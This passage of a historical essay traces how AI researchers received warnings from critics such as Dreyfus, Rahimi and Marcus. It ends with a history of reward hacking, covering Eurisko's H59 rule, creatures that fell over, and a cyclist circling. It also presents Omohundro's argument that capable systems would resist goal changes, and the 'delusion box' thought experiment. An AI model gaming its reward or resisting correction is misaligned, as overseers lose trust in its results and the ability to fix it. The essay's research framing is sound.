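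The reasons that researchers gave for ignoring Dreyfus also count against Crevier. Minsky dismissed philosophical critics in general, including polite ones. Edward Feigenbaum, a leading builder of expert systems, objected to phenomenology, which he called a "ball of fluff". If Dreyfus had been courteous, he would still have been a philosopher who drew on Heidegger and told engineers that their main tool couldn't do the job. Researchers might have kept having lunch with him, but it's hard to see which research programme would have started sooner.

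### Two harsh insiders

Eleven years after Dreyfus's paper, Drew McDermott, a young AI researcher trained at MIT, published *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (1976) in a newsletter for AI researchers. The title referred to his colleagues' stupidity, and he wrote that saying anything good about anyone was beyond the paper's scope.

McDermott's best-known complaint was about "wishful mnemonics", the habit of naming part of a program after the ability its author hopes it has. If a programmer calls a program's main loop "UNDERSTAND", readers (and the programmer) may assume that it understands something. He suggested calling it "G0034" and seeing whether anyone still believed that it did. He made the same complaint about the General Problem Solver, the program by Newell, Shaw and Simon that Dreyfus had attacked, and said its grand name had caused a lot of needless excitement. He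 also mocked researchers who described ambitious programs when they had written only a preliminary version, and he wanted the field to publish careful accounts of its failures.

Much of this overlaps with Dreyfus's complaint that AI researchers claimed more than their programs could do. But McDermott went on to a long career in the field as a professor at Yale, and researchers still cite the paper with affection. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell revived the phrase "wishful mnemonics" in 2021 to criticise claims about deep learning. The paper earned the grade of "acknowledged", but researchers still name parts of their systems after mental abilities such as attention and memory, and there is little evidence that the paper changed anyone's habits.

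Ali Rahimi, a researcher at Google, gave his warning to a much larger audience. At the NIPS conference in December 2017, he and Benjamin Recht of Berkeley received an award for a paper they had written ten years earlier. A committee had chosen the paper, according to the conference's opening slides, so Rahimi spoke as someone the field had just honoured. In his acceptance speech, he said that machine learning had become alchemy. He said researchers didn't know why some of their methods worked and others failed, and chose between them by trial and error. The audience applauded for 40 seconds, according to Matthew Hutson's *AI researchers allege that machine learning is alchemy* (*Science*, 2018).

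Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook and had worked on neural networks since the 1980s, did not applaud the talk and posted a reply almost at once. In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, he wrote of Rahimi's comparison, "It's insulting, yes. But never mind that: It's wrong!" He argued that inventions usually come before the theory that explains them, as telescopes came before a theory of optics and steam engines before thermodynamics. He also thought the criticism was dangerous, because researchers who insisted on methods with theoretical guarantees had abandoned neural networks for more than ten years, even though the networks worked. He compared this to looking for lost car keys under a street light when you know you dropped them somewhere else. He said that if Rahimi was unhappy with the state of the theory, he should work on it.

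Rahimi hadn't demanded theory too early, though the history LeCun recounts is a good warning against doing so. The blog post *Alchemy, Rigour and Engineering* (2017) makes this objection while praising LeCun's points about engineering. In *Response to Yann LeCun*, Rahimi thanked LeCun for a thoughtful reaction and agreed that "alchemical approaches are important". He said he wanted simple experiments and simple theorems, partly so that newcomers could learn what experienced researchers like LeCun knew from intuition.

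Rahimi and Recht softened the message further in *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017). They wrote that they hadn't meant "alchemy" as a pejorative and weren't asking the field to slow down. They regretted the phrase "rigor police", which they had meant as a metaphor for a researcher's inner critic but which had backfired. Rahimi had also left out, from stage fright, a sentence praising a popular technique called batch normalisation, so the passage about how little anyone understood it had sounded dismissive. They also corrected a technical example after the problem it showed turned out to be an ordinary software bug, not a fragile algorithm. These retreats show that they wanted to stay on good terms with their colleagues, and Dreyfus made no comparable ones.

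The word "alchemy" didn't have to offend. *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018), a post on a theoretical computer science blog, says that its author often compares early cryptography to alchemy when teaching the subject.

By the following April, Rahimi and several collaborators had presented a paper with examples and remedies at another leading conference. In one example, other researchers had removed most of the complexity from one of the best translation systems, and it translated English into German and French better as a result. Its designers evidently hadn't known which parts were useful. Rahimi's group recommended deleting parts of a system one at a time to see what each contributes (an "ablation study"), checking whether an improvement in one area makes another worse, and reporting results under many different settings. LeCun hadn't changed his mind. "It's not alchemy,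 it's engineering," he told *Science*, and "engineering is messy."

The debate continued at respected institutions. The Institute for Advanced Study, in *Deep Learning*, announced a panel on whether the field was alchemy or science, with LeCun among the speakers. Evidence that the talk changed practice is harder to find. Ablation studies are now routine in machine-learning papers, but researchers already ran them before 2017, as in the translation example. Theoretical work on deep learning has also grown, but LeCun was already organising a workshop on it when Rahimi spoke. The field still mostly rewards systems that beat a benchmark, one of the habits Rahimi and Recht had complained about.

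### Comparing the cases

Sorting the cases by tone and by membership makes the gaps in the evidence easier to see.

| | Harsh | Mild |
|---|---|---|
| Insider | McDermott (1976): still cited, habits unchanged. Rahimi (2017): ovation, long debate, little change traceable to the talk | Bar-Hillel on translation (1960): funding later collapsed. McCarthy on expert systems (1984): right about the flaw, but not about the remedy. Szegedy's group (2013): a large research field |
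| Outsider | Dreyfus (1965): angry replies, no research programme | Wiener (1960): a rebuttal, then decades of little work. Security researchers (2004 to 2013): mostly unnoticed in deep learning |

Harsh insiders got a friendlier reception than mild outsiders, which suggests that being an insider matters more than tone. But the table has only one well-documented case of a harsh outsider. The psychologist Gary Marcus could be a second, though people disagree about how harsh he is and how far outside the field. A month after Rahimi's ovation, a former NIPS chair answered Marcus's critique of deep learning with at least ten tweets (Synced, 2018). There are only two cases of harsh insiders, and both are famous because people liked them. An insider whose rudeness ended their career would probably be missing from the table. The mild outsiders are also a mixed group, because the security researchers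 among them had good standing in their own field and published in machine-learning venues.

The insiders also made a different claim. Dreyfus and Rahimi both called the field alchemy, but Dreyfus meant that its current approach would never reach its goal, and he wanted researchers to abandon it. Rahimi meant that the field was getting good results without understanding them, and he wanted researchers to continue with more rigor. Dreyfus also accused named people of misleading the public, while Rahimi said "we" and so included himself in the criticism. Any of these differences could explain much of the gap in reception, and eight cases are too few to separate their effects.

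### Experiments on aggressive language

Psychologists can separate tone from content by giving people the same argument in different words. Laura König and Regina Jucks did this in 2019 with a scientific debate about health. The speaker accused the other side of "a series of methodological mistakes" in the neutral version and called the mistakes "really dumb" in the aggressive one. The researchers also varied whether the speaker was a scientist or a lobbyist. People who heard the aggressive version rated the speaker as less trustworthy and the information as less credible.

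The effect may not be specific to hostility, since enthusiastic language also lowered credibility in a companion experiment, *Influence of Enthusiastic Language on the Credibility of Health Information*. Perhaps people expect scientists to sound neutral and distrust any who don't.

Other results are less consistent. Yuan, Besley and Lou (2018), in *Does being a jerk work?*, ran two studies of a scientist writing aggressively about a risk on a blog. Readers liked the aggressive scientist less but may have thought the message was better. Yuan and Besley (2018), in *Talking aggressively about GMOs?*, tested aggressive writing about genetically modified food in two experiments, with 229 and 268 participants. This time aggression lowered ratings of both the scientist and the message.

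These ratings all measure opinions of the speaker or the message, and a reader can dislike both and still change their mind. The best test of persuasion is much larger. *Hostility has a trivial effect on persuasiveness of rebutting science denialism* (Schmid and Werner, 2023) reports four preregistered experiments with 3,226 American adults. Participants read an invented social media argument between a science denier and someone defending the science. Three of the experiments were about a vaccine for a fictitious disease, and the fourth was about genetically modified food. Each side's tone was either neutral or hostile, and in some versions nobody answered the denier. Participants reported their attitudes and intentions before and after reading.

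Schmid and Werner had expected hostility to make both sides less persuasive, and had decided to treat any effect below 0.2 standard deviations as too small to matter. At that size, a random reader of the polite version would be more persuaded than a random reader of the hostile version only about 56 per cent of the time. When they pooled the experiments, most of the effects of hostility were below that threshold. An angry rebuttal was much better than none, but hostility consistently made a message seem less competent.

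In *Keep Calm in Heated Debates*, Tkotz, Kienhues and colleagues (2021) reported a similar result from 222 trainee teachers who read a newspaper article about two experts who disagreed. Incivility made the experts seem less trustworthy but didn't make their findings seem less useful. Together, the experiments suggest that rudeness reliably lowers people's opinion of the critic but lowers their opinion of the claim much less.

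Dreyfus's tone may have hurt him more than these experiments suggest. The participants were mostly members of the public, students or trainee teachers, not scientists. They were also watching other people's quarrels, whereas AI researchers who read Dreyfus were reading about themselves and their friends. And the experimenters made sure that everyone read the message, but busy researchers choose what to read and can easily skip a critic who seems incompetent. If a harsh tone makes a critic seem less competent, it could therefore drive away many readers, even if those who do read on are just as persuaded.

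### Experiments on outside critics

In experiments on criticism from outsiders, the participants do belong to the group being criticized. In *It's OK if we say it, but you can't*, Hornsey, Oppes and Svensson (2002) had Australians read critical comments about Australia from either an Australian or a foreigner, then repeated the experiment with comments about university students. People tolerated criticism from a member of the group surprisingly well but became defensive when the same words came from an outsider. A third experiment traced the difference to the motives people saw behind the criticism, which they thought was more legitimate and more constructive when it came from insiders.

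In a later experiment by Matthew Hornsey, Australians read an interview in which someone called Australians racist and uncultured. According to the University of Queensland's *It's ok if we say it, but no-one else can* (2004), only 5 per cent strongly disagreed when the speaker was Australian, but half did when the speaker was English. Having lived in Australia for years did not help the English critic. Better arguments don't seem to help either, according to *Shooting the messenger* (Esposo, Hornsey and Spoor, 2013).

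Some people will pay to act on this resentment. *Beyond motivated reasoning* (Thurmer and McCrea, 2018) reports five experiments with 787 participants, in which group members gave up money to punish outsiders who had criticised them.

*Disentangling the intergroup sensitivity effect* points out that many of the early experiments had too few participants to measure the effect reliably. It reports a larger, preregistered experiment that found the effect again, but found an even bigger one among bystanders who belonged to neither group. That is hard to explain if people are simply defending their own side. They may also be enforcing a rule against criticising other people's groups.

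The AI cases fit this research fairly well, since McDermott and Rahimi got the benefit of the doubt about their motives and Dreyfus didn't. *Keeping it in-house* (Hornsey, de Bruijn and colleagues, 2005) found that people think less of members who criticise the group in front of outsiders. McDermott wrote for a newsletter that AI researchers read and Rahimi spoke at their own conference, while Dreyfus's paper reached the *New Yorker*. In another pair of studies, people were more willing to change when the criticism was of their competence rather than their morality, even when the critic was an outsider. Dreyfus criticised both, and one of Papert's three chapters, "Liars?", is about the criticism of Simon's honesty.

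But national character isn't a technical subject. An Englishwoman who has lived in Sydney for ten years may know as much about Australian racism as an Australian does, so ignoring her is plain prejudice. Dreyfus was making claims about programming, and Papert gave specific examples of what he saw as Dreyfus's mistakes, such as writing as if a computer could find an item in a long list only by checking every entry. AI researchers discounted Dreyfus's criticism partly because he lacked expertise, which was reasonable. The experiments suggest that they would probably still have discounted it somewhat if he had been an excellent programmer.

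### Attention and evasion

Harsh critics can reasonably reply that politeness gets ignored. Kohout and colleagues found in 2023 that social media posts displaying anger attract more visual attention. Dreyfus had already published a half-page objection to a talk by Simon in 1961, but Armer hadn't heard of it when he hired Dreyfus. *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* sold very well for a RAND paper and provoked Papert into writing a long rebuttal. Q's forceful paper against Weber is a similar case from physics. A speech about the need for more ablation studies in machine learning, with no mention of alchemy, probably wouldn't have got a 40-second ovation or a reply from LeCun.

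So a harsh tone can get a warning the lowest grade of heeding, but it also affects which parts of the warning people respond to. Papert spent pages on whether Simon had lied, LeCun began by responding to the insult, and Rahimi and Recht had to explain what they had meant by "police". An attack also gives its targets a reason to stop reading, even if they have no answer to the rest.

Harsh critics also complain that people who object to their tone are avoiding the content. Among the replies to Dreyfus, this charge fits Simon's best, because Simon had made the forecasts, and advising Dreyfus to recover his sense of humour did nothing to defend them. It doesn't fit Papert, who complained about the abuse and then went through the arguments, or LeCun, who dismissed the insult in a sentence. A fair test is whether the people who object to a critic's tone have answered the same point elsewhere,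 or when someone politer made it. Dreyfus expanded his paper into the book *What Computers Can't Do* in 1972, and AI researchers published a few critical reviews but otherwise didn't respond. When McCorduck asked why they hadn't made more effort to contradict him if he was so wrong-headed, one researcher told her that he was "too silly to take seriously".

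## Brittleness of deep learning: an outside critic and inside critics

The critic who most resembles Dreyfus is Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University who began his career studying how children learn language. Marcus knew neural networks much better than Dreyfus knew programming. He had experimented on them in the 1990s, and he founded Geometric Intelligence, a machine-learning company that Uber bought. But he had argued for decades that minds work by manipulating symbols, which made him look like an advocate for the rival camp. Over the next two years or so, several insiders gave a similar warning about brittleness, and their colleagues received it much better.

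### One weakness behind ten complaints

On 2 January 2018 Marcus posted *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal*, which lists ten concerns, including that deep learning needed too much data, couldn't tell causes from correlations, was hard to inspect, and was easily fooled. He traced many of these problems to one weakness, which is that networks do well on inputs close to their training examples but break down on inputs further from them.

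His clearest illustration was an experiment he had run in 1997 on the small networks of the time. Marcus trained them to copy a binary number from input to output, with one unit for each digit, but used only even numbers. The networks could then copy some even numbers they hadn't seen, but they failed on every odd one, turning 15 (1111) into 14 (1110), for example. Even numbers end in 0 in binary, so the networks had presumably learned to leave the last output off whatever the input. Adding more units or layers didn't help.

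For modern networks, Marcus relied mostly on other people's measurements. Robin Jia and Percy Liang had inserted a distracting sentence into the passages of a reading test, and the average accuracy of sixteen models fell from 75 to 36 per cent. Researchers at the company Vicarious had found that a system that played the video game Breakout well failed if they changed the height of the paddle. Deep-learning researchers could check these results without trusting Marcus, and few disputed them. The researchers objected instead to his inference that deep learning needed help from a different kind of method, above all symbol manipulation.

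The paper's tone is fairly mild. Marcus wanted to keep deep learning as "one tool among many", and he said only that it "may well be approaching a wall". In March 2022 he published an essay in the magazine Nautilus with a less hedged title, *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*. One of his examples was GPT-3, then the best-known language model. He and a colleague had given it a story about a thirsty person with a cold who accidentally adds a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice. GPT-3 continued the story by having the person drink the mixture and die.

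The essay mainly criticized scaling, the strategy of improving models by making them larger and training them on more data. Researchers at OpenAI had found that language models improved predictably as they grew. Marcus replied that the researchers had measured word prediction rather than understanding, and that the trend might not last. He thought the field might already be close to diminishing returns. He also pointed to a 2021 contest in NetHack, a game that generates a new dungeon each time, in which a purely symbolic program beat the best deep-learning entry 3 to 1.

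### What deep-learning researchers replied

Thomas Dietterich, the former NIPS chair, answered Marcus's 2018 paper in a string of tweets. Marcus had described deep learning as a way of mapping inputs to outputs. Dietterich objected that networks also learn internal representations. A translation network, for example, encodes a sentence as a representation and generates a translation from it, and this worked better than anything symbolic AI had produced. In a tweet reprinted in TNW's *That's not how any of this works*, he also complained that Marcus barely addressed such accomplishments.

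LeCun called Dietterich "exactly right" and, according to Synced, said the number of valuable recommendations Marcus had made was "exactly zero". He also suggested that Marcus had confused deep learning with supervised learning, in which people label every training example. This was unfair, since Marcus explicitly distinguishes the two in his paper. But LeCun had identified an important disagreement, because Marcus doubted that learning without labels would solve the problems he had listed. Language models, which learn mainly by predicting unlabelled text, went on to solve many of them.

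In *Some things @GaryMarcus might say*, Marcus recalls that LeCun once called him his favourite critic, and that their friendship ended when LeCun dismissed the 2018 paper as "mostly wrong". They quarrelled again later that year, after Marcus shared an interview in which Yoshua Bengio said that deep learning had to be extended to reasoning and causality. LeCun told Marcus to stop making a career of criticising deep learning "without proposing practical alternatives".

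In *Why Robot Brains Need Symbols* (2018), Marcus wrote that LeCun had denied his right to criticise because Marcus didn't develop algorithms. LeCun was more reasonable than that in what seems to be the same exchange, writing that people may obviously criticise without offering an alternative but can't get credit for solving a problem unless they propose a solution. Marcus proposed one in a 2020 paper. According to *Gary Marcus: Four Steps Towards Robust Artificial Intelligence*, a forum post on that paper, deep-learning specialists had often objected that he only criticised.

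A former professor wrote in *Deep Learning Part 1* (2019), a post for the machine-learning company BigML, that Marcus and LeCun were often talking past each other. He found Marcus unaware of some basic truths about machine learning, or determined to ignore them, while LeCun "seems to basically agree" with Marcus's ideas in a way that didn't satisfy him.

### Did LeCun take Marcus's points without credit?

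By 2022 LeCun was saying publicly that most existing approaches would never lead to true intelligence, as ZDNET's *Meta's AI guru LeCun* reported, and he had posted a long paper on what should come next. Marcus (2022), in *How New are Yann LeCun's "New" Ideas?*, replied that he himself had said nearly all of it before, some almost word for word. The table compares Marcus's examples with two others, on reasoning and scaling, that draw partly on earlier or later statements.

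| Subject | Marcus | LeCun | How the claims differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep learning's role | 2018: "one tool among many" | 2022: "necessary but not sufficient" | Marcus wants to add symbolic methods, LeCun a new kind of learned model |
| The ladder | 2012: a better ladder won't necessarily reach the moon | 2022: this ladder won't get us to the moon | Hardly at all |
| Reinforcement learning (learning from rewards) | 2018: misleading to say that it learns concepts | 2022: it will never be enough for intelligence | Marcus is describing one system's limits, LeCun a whole method's |
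| Reasoning | 2018: deep learning has "little to offer" on common-sense problems | 2015: progress will need learning combined with complex reasoning. 2022: AI must be able to reason | LeCun wants networks to do the reasoning |
| Language models | 2020: expecting reasoning to emerge from more text is "like waiting for a miracle" | 2022: language alone will never be enough | Marcus misses explicit models of the world, LeCun experience beyond text |
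| Scaling | 2022: the case for it has "serious holes" | 2025: scaling language models won't reach human level | Very little |

The ladder image, which looks like the most damning match, was not original to Marcus. He introduced it in 2012 as an old parable, and Dreyfus had used a version with a tree in 1965. The reinforcement-learning example is the weakest, because Marcus had noted in December 2018 that LeCun was "rightly critical" of deep reinforcement learning. The 2015 statement on reasoning comes from a review of deep learning that LeCun wrote with Bengio and Hinton. According to Synced, the same three agreed at a conference in October 2017 that deep learning was no longer on the fast track. LeCun also accepted a list of points of agreement that Marcus sent him before a debate that year. Marcus's paper appeared the following January, so LeCun can't have taken those points from it, although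 Marcus's earlier writing might have influenced him.

The last two are the closest matches, and Marcus was first on both. Even so, he and LeCun want different things. LeCun told an interviewer in *Computer scientist Yann LeCun* that as a student he read a debate between Noam Chomsky and Jean Piaget and decided that Chomsky must be wrong about inborn language, because "we learn everything". Marcus comes from Chomsky's side of that debate and wants researchers to build in the machinery for handling symbols. When LeCun and the philosopher Jacob Browning wrote in 2022 that everyone in deep learning accepts the need for symbol manipulation, Marcus was right to object that the 2015 review had called for replacing it. But an architecture that learns to reason is different from the hybrid Marcus had been recommending.

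In 2022 Marcus declined to accuse LeCun of plagiarism, because he thought LeCun had probably reached his conclusions honestly. In 2025, after an admiring profile in the *Wall Street Journal*, Marcus accused him of "the plagiarism of ideas", which the US Office of Research Integrity defines as appropriating someone's idea without credit. Marcus now said LeCun had also failed to credit other people, including pioneers of the image-recognition networks for which LeCun is famous. But reaching a conclusion independently isn't appropriation, and Marcus added little evidence that LeCun had appropriated Marcus's own points.

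Marcus also wrote in 2025 that LeCun became sharply critical of language models only after ChatGPT had eclipsed his employer, Meta. Marcus's own 2022 article, published before ChatGPT was released, contradicts this. It quotes LeCun and Browning as writing that a system trained on language alone would never approximate human intelligence, even if it trained until the heat death of the universe. LeCun did praise Meta's language model Galactica as "amazing work" that November, but he could have admired the model and still doubted that it would lead to human-level AI.

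The dated statements don't show that LeCun took the ideas from Marcus, but Marcus has a better case that LeCun treated him discourteously. LeCun knew the 2018 paper and had attacked it in public, yet he didn't mention it when he later defended some similar conclusions. He owed Marcus an acknowledgement. He also told ZDNET that Marcus was "not an AI person" and had never written a peer-reviewed paper on AI. Marcus had written several, and ZDNET added his rebuttal.

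### Measuring the problem from inside

Benjamin Recht, who had shared the award behind the "alchemy" speech with Ali Rahimi, took a different approach and built new test sets for image classifiers with colleagues at Berkeley. Researchers had been tuning classifiers against the same few test sets for years, so good scores might have reflected a fit to those particular images. The first study, *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2018), appeared six months after the speech and used a small, popular set of images. A larger study, *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019), added ImageNet, the benchmark that had made deep learning famous.

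They imitated the original procedures as closely as they could. For ImageNet, they took photographs from the same website and roughly the same years, and paid online workers to check the labels using the original instructions. Every model did worse on the new images. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The best ImageNet model went from 82.9 to 72.2 per cent, and AlexNet from 56.5 to 44.0. When a model was counted as correct if the right label was among its top five guesses, the best model's drop was equivalent to about five years of progress.

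Recht and colleagues split the difference between the error on the old test ($L_S$) and the error on the new one ($L_{S'}$) into three parts:

$$L_S - L_{S'} = (L_S - L_D) + (L_D - L_{D'}) + (L_{D'} - L_{S'})$$

Here $L_D$ and $L_{D'}$ are the errors a model would make on an unlimited supply of old-style and new-style images. The first part is the effect of tuning models to the old test, the second is any real difference between the two kinds of image, and the third is chance. With 10,000 new ImageNet photographs, chance could account for about one point. Each extra point on the old ImageNet test came with about 1.1 points on the new one, and the models kept almost the same ranking. If tuning were the cause, the newest models should have gained on the old test without gaining much on the new one.

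This was partly good news, because the progress on ImageNet was real. Recht's group had initially doubted the benchmark scores but reported evidence against their own suspicion. They concluded that the classifiers were brittle in another way, since slightly harder images caused a large drop in accuracy.

*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) later weakened that conclusion. Recht's group had matched the difficulty of the old and new images using the share of workers who agreed that an image fitted its label. With only a few workers per image, some unclear photographs score well by luck, so a set chosen for high scores contains more hard images than it appears to. After Engstrom and colleagues measured the scores again and corrected for this, only about 3.6 points of an 11.7-point drop remained unexplained, which meant that most of the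 apparent brittleness came from harder photographs. Researchers had welcomed the finding before anyone knew this, so their quick acceptance wasn't a sign that the original interpretation was right.

### A friendlier reception for a similar essay

Recht's measurements may only partly explain why he was received differently from Marcus, who wrote an essay. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues also wrote an essay, *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), which collects other people's results, and its thesis is close to Marcus's. They argued that many of deep learning's failures are symptoms of one problem: networks learn shortcuts, which are rules that work on the usual tests but fail under different conditions.

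A network trained to recognise cows may recognise grass instead, so it fails when the cow is on a beach. Another network learned to detect pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for example from a metal token visible on the scan, and combined that with the hospital's pneumonia rate. Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. When the researchers moved the shapes, the network did no better than guessing, because it had learned their positions, not their shapes.

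An ordinary test can't reveal such a shortcut, because it uses data of the same kind as the training set. In April 2020, Geirhos and colleagues therefore recommended tests that deliberately differ from the training data. They also doubted that simply using much more data would remove shortcuts, since large datasets contain systematic biases too. Marcus later said he was probably the first person to question pure scaling publicly, in 2022, but Geirhos's group had already questioned at least part of it.

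DeepLearning.AI, an education company founded by Andrew Ng, covered both Marcus and Geirhos. *A Smoldering Conflict Flares* describes Marcus as waging "a tireless Twitter campaign" to lower deep learning's standing. *When Models Take Shortcuts* presents the work of Geirhos and his colleagues as a new research finding. The contrast is striking because the two diagnoses were so similar, though the company wasn't neutral, since Marcus had singled out Ng's forecasts as hype.

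### Citation, use and the size of the request

Marcus's paper drew attention quickly. Dietterich answered it within about two days, and before the end of January 2018 *Solutions to problems with deep learning* (2018) offered a rival theory as a solution to several of his concerns. By July a survey of the field, *Recent Advances in Deep Learning* (2018), had included his list, and in December 2020 an entire paper, *Limitations of Deep Neural Networks* (2020), discussed it. These writers used his paper as a summary of what deep learning couldn't do, but it gave experimenters no new test to run.

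Recht and colleagues presented their ImageNet study as a talk at a leading conference in 2019, a few months after posting it. They had also released the new images, so anybody with a classifier could repeat the test. In its March 2026 edition, Paper Digest, a service that ranks research papers, listed the study as the seventh most influential paper from that conference. Researchers still report scores on the new test set. They acknowledged Marcus's warning at least as fast as Recht's, but Recht's went on to reach the "researched" grade of heeding.

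Recht's case also gives a rough check on whether standing mattered, because he helped give a harsh warning in December 2017 and a restrained one six months later, and his reputation is unlikely to have changed much in between. The first, a speech, had little traceable effect, while the measurements in the second became part of how people test image classifiers. This fits the evidence explanation, although downloading a test set is also easier than changing one's research habits.

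Tone alone doesn't explain how Marcus was received. His 2018 paper is politer than Rahimi's speech, which the audience applauded. His later manner probably did hurt him, especially his habit of pointing out that he had said things first. Researchers who conceded a point to him were likely to give up the credit for it too, so they had good reason to stay quiet. Being an outsider must also have hurt him, as the experiments on criticism of groups would predict. Still, some insiders would talk to him. In December 2019, he and Bengio held a debate that DeepLearning.AI called "remarkably civil", and both said that the camps needed to work together.

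The critics also asked for very different things. Recht and Geirhos wanted better tests, which deep-learning researchers could build with the skills they had, whereas Marcus wanted those researchers to take up symbols, which many had spent their careers trying to do without. This fits the interests explanation, and so does LeCun's later experience. He had a Turing Award (computing's highest honour) and as much standing as anyone in the field. In April 2024 he told TNW that on the path to human-level intelligence, language models were "an off-ramp, a distraction, a dead end", and Storyboard18 reported that he was still saying so in January 2026. Journalists covered him much more favourably than Marcus, but the leading companies kept building language models, so a request to abandon the field's most successful method seems to fail whoever makes it.

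### Where the claims stand in 2026

By 2025 most AI researchers shared the doubt about scaling. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a leading scientific society, surveyed 475 people, mostly academics, for a report that year. About 76 per cent thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. Marcus rightly cites the survey as evidence that LeCun is far from the only sceptic.

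The survey is much weaker evidence that Marcus was right, or that he had persuaded anyone. A respondent who expected deep learning to transform most work but fall just short of AGI would have given the same answer as one who thought it had hit a wall in 2022. Academics have some interest in believing that something other than larger models will matter, because they can't afford to train the largest ones. The survey also came before the results of 2026.

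Those results have made many of Marcus's specific claims outdated. In 2018 he wrote that deep learning had little to offer on common-sense questions, such as whether you can make a salad out of a polyester shirt, and that no training set would show how to free a rope from a bicycle's spokes. Language models now answer such questions easily. In 2022 he wrote that deep learning struggled even with arithmetic and that scaling was faltering on reasoning. Deep learning models now prove theorems that had defeated mathematicians for decades, and they often finish programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day.

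Marcus has defended the essay, writing two years after he published it that he would raise the same concerns again. He told Communications of the ACM that the essay was about why scaling wouldn't lead to AGI. That claim is still unresolved, but his description leaves out the essay's suggestion that returns were already diminishing, which was the claim people could check soonest.

A better defence of Marcus is that today's systems don't depend on scaling alone. Many also learn by trial and error, and they write and run ordinary computer programs, which manipulate symbols. Marcus already counted AlphaGo, the Go program that combined neural networks with a symbolic search, as a hybrid. But he also says that virtually all software is built on symbols, and by that standard almost any useful AI system would confirm his view. He recommended that researchers build symbolic machinery into their models,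 but the models that overtook his examples mostly learned to use symbolic tools instead.

LeCun's claims have held up no better. OODA Loop reports that he said language models "cannot reason in any reasonable definition of the term and cannot plan", but models that prove new theorems do reason. His claim that language models will never reach human-level intelligence by themselves remains unresolved, as does Marcus's.

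Other complaints still hold. Researchers can't fully explain why a large network gives a particular answer. Language models need far more text than people do. LeCun estimated in 2024 that a person would need around 100,000 years to read what a leading model trains on. Brittleness also remains a problem. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), a text on models that combine images and language, warns that models with strong scores on ordinary photographs may do much worse on medical images, charts or pictures in unusual lighting.

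*The Geometry of Robustness* (2026) illustrates the trade-off with CLIP, a model that learned from captioned images. Extra training on ImageNet raised CLIP's accuracy there from 68 to 81 per cent, but lowered it from 78 to 66 per cent on ImageNet-R, a collection of drawings, sculptures and other renditions of familiar objects. After this training, CLIP scored 71 per cent on Recht's test set, almost 11 points lower than on ImageNet, though Engstrom's correction suggests that much of this gap comes from harder photographs. CLIP is now an old and fairly small model, so these figures are weak evidence of how often the strongest systems fail in this way.

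## Reward hacking: a warning rewritten for machine-learning researchers

Recht and Geirhos gave warnings much like Marcus's without trying to restate his. With reward hacking, a group of insiders read the outsiders' warning, found it interesting, and deliberately rewrote it for their colleagues. This is about as close as AI history comes to a test of how presentation affects whether researchers heed a warning, although the rewriting also changed the messenger and some of the content.

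### Thirty years of anecdotes

Wiener described literal-minded machines in 1960, and by about 1983 a program had produced a real example. Eurisko, which Douglas Lenat developed at Stanford, searched for useful rules of thumb and scored each one's worth. A rule called H59 got the highest possible score by taking partial credit for other rules' discoveries. The programmers fixed this by moving part of the code to a protected area that the rules couldn't alter.

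Lenat had won a major prize for young AI researchers in 1976, so his colleagues had little reason to doubt him. But people treated H59 and later examples as amusing bugs. In 1994 Karl Sims tried to evolve virtual creatures that would walk or crawl to a target, and got tall, rigid ones that reached it by falling over. In 1998 researchers at the Niels Bohr Institute in Copenhagen rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but forgot to penalise it for riding away, so it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

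The cyclist example led to some theoretical work in 1999, when Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell used it in working out which extra rewards a designer can add without changing the best strategy. But nobody built a research field on the general problem, although the demonstrations were clear and easy to repeat. This suggests that a good demonstration is not enough to make researchers heed a warning.

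The general warning came from people outside mainstream machine learning. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro retold the story of H59. He argued that a capable enough system would guard against such counterfeit success as a threat to its real goal, and would resist people who tried to change that goal. In 2011, Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau reached a different conclusion about systems that seek reward for its own sake. They argued that an ideally intelligent reward-seeker would use an imagined "delusion box", which lets an agent alter what it perceives, to show itself high rewards. In *Superintelligence* (2014), which many AI researchers disliked, the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested that a machine told to make people smile might paralyse their faces into permanent grins.

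This was all theory about machines nobody could build. Omohundro, Ring and Orseau also presented their papers at conferences on artificial general intelligence, which few machine-learning researchers attended.

### Accidents and a cleaning robot

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Amodei, Olah and colleagues restated the warning in terms machine-learning researchers already used. The six researchers worked at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. They called their subject "accidents", meaning unintended and harmful behaviour caused by poor design, which made it sound like ordinary safety engineering. They listed five problems: reward hacking, damaging side effects, goals that take a lot of time or effort to check, dangerous exploration during learning, and inputs that differ from the training data.

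"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" uses an office-cleaning robot as its running example. A robot rewarded for seeing no mess can close its eyes, and one rewarded for each mess it cleans up can make new ones. If the designers reward bleach use because the robot usually cleans more when it uses more bleach, it can pour bleach down the drain. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

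Amodei and colleagues also argued that hacks have common causes, which researchers can study. For instance, a robot usually sees only part of its surroundings, so a reward based on what it sees will encourage it to hide things. Complicated systems have more bugs to exploit, and a reward that a neural network calculates may be open to adversarial examples. This argument answered the view that every hack is one designer's mistake, which had kept H59 and the cyclist as anecdotes.

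"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" suggested about ten partial remedies. One was the trip wire, a tempting loophole that designers deliberately leave open and monitor to find out whether a system will exploit it. The paper also proposed turning Ring and Orseau's thought experiment into experiments a graduate student could try. In a rich enough physics simulation, for example, an agent might learn to bend the light that reaches its own sensors.

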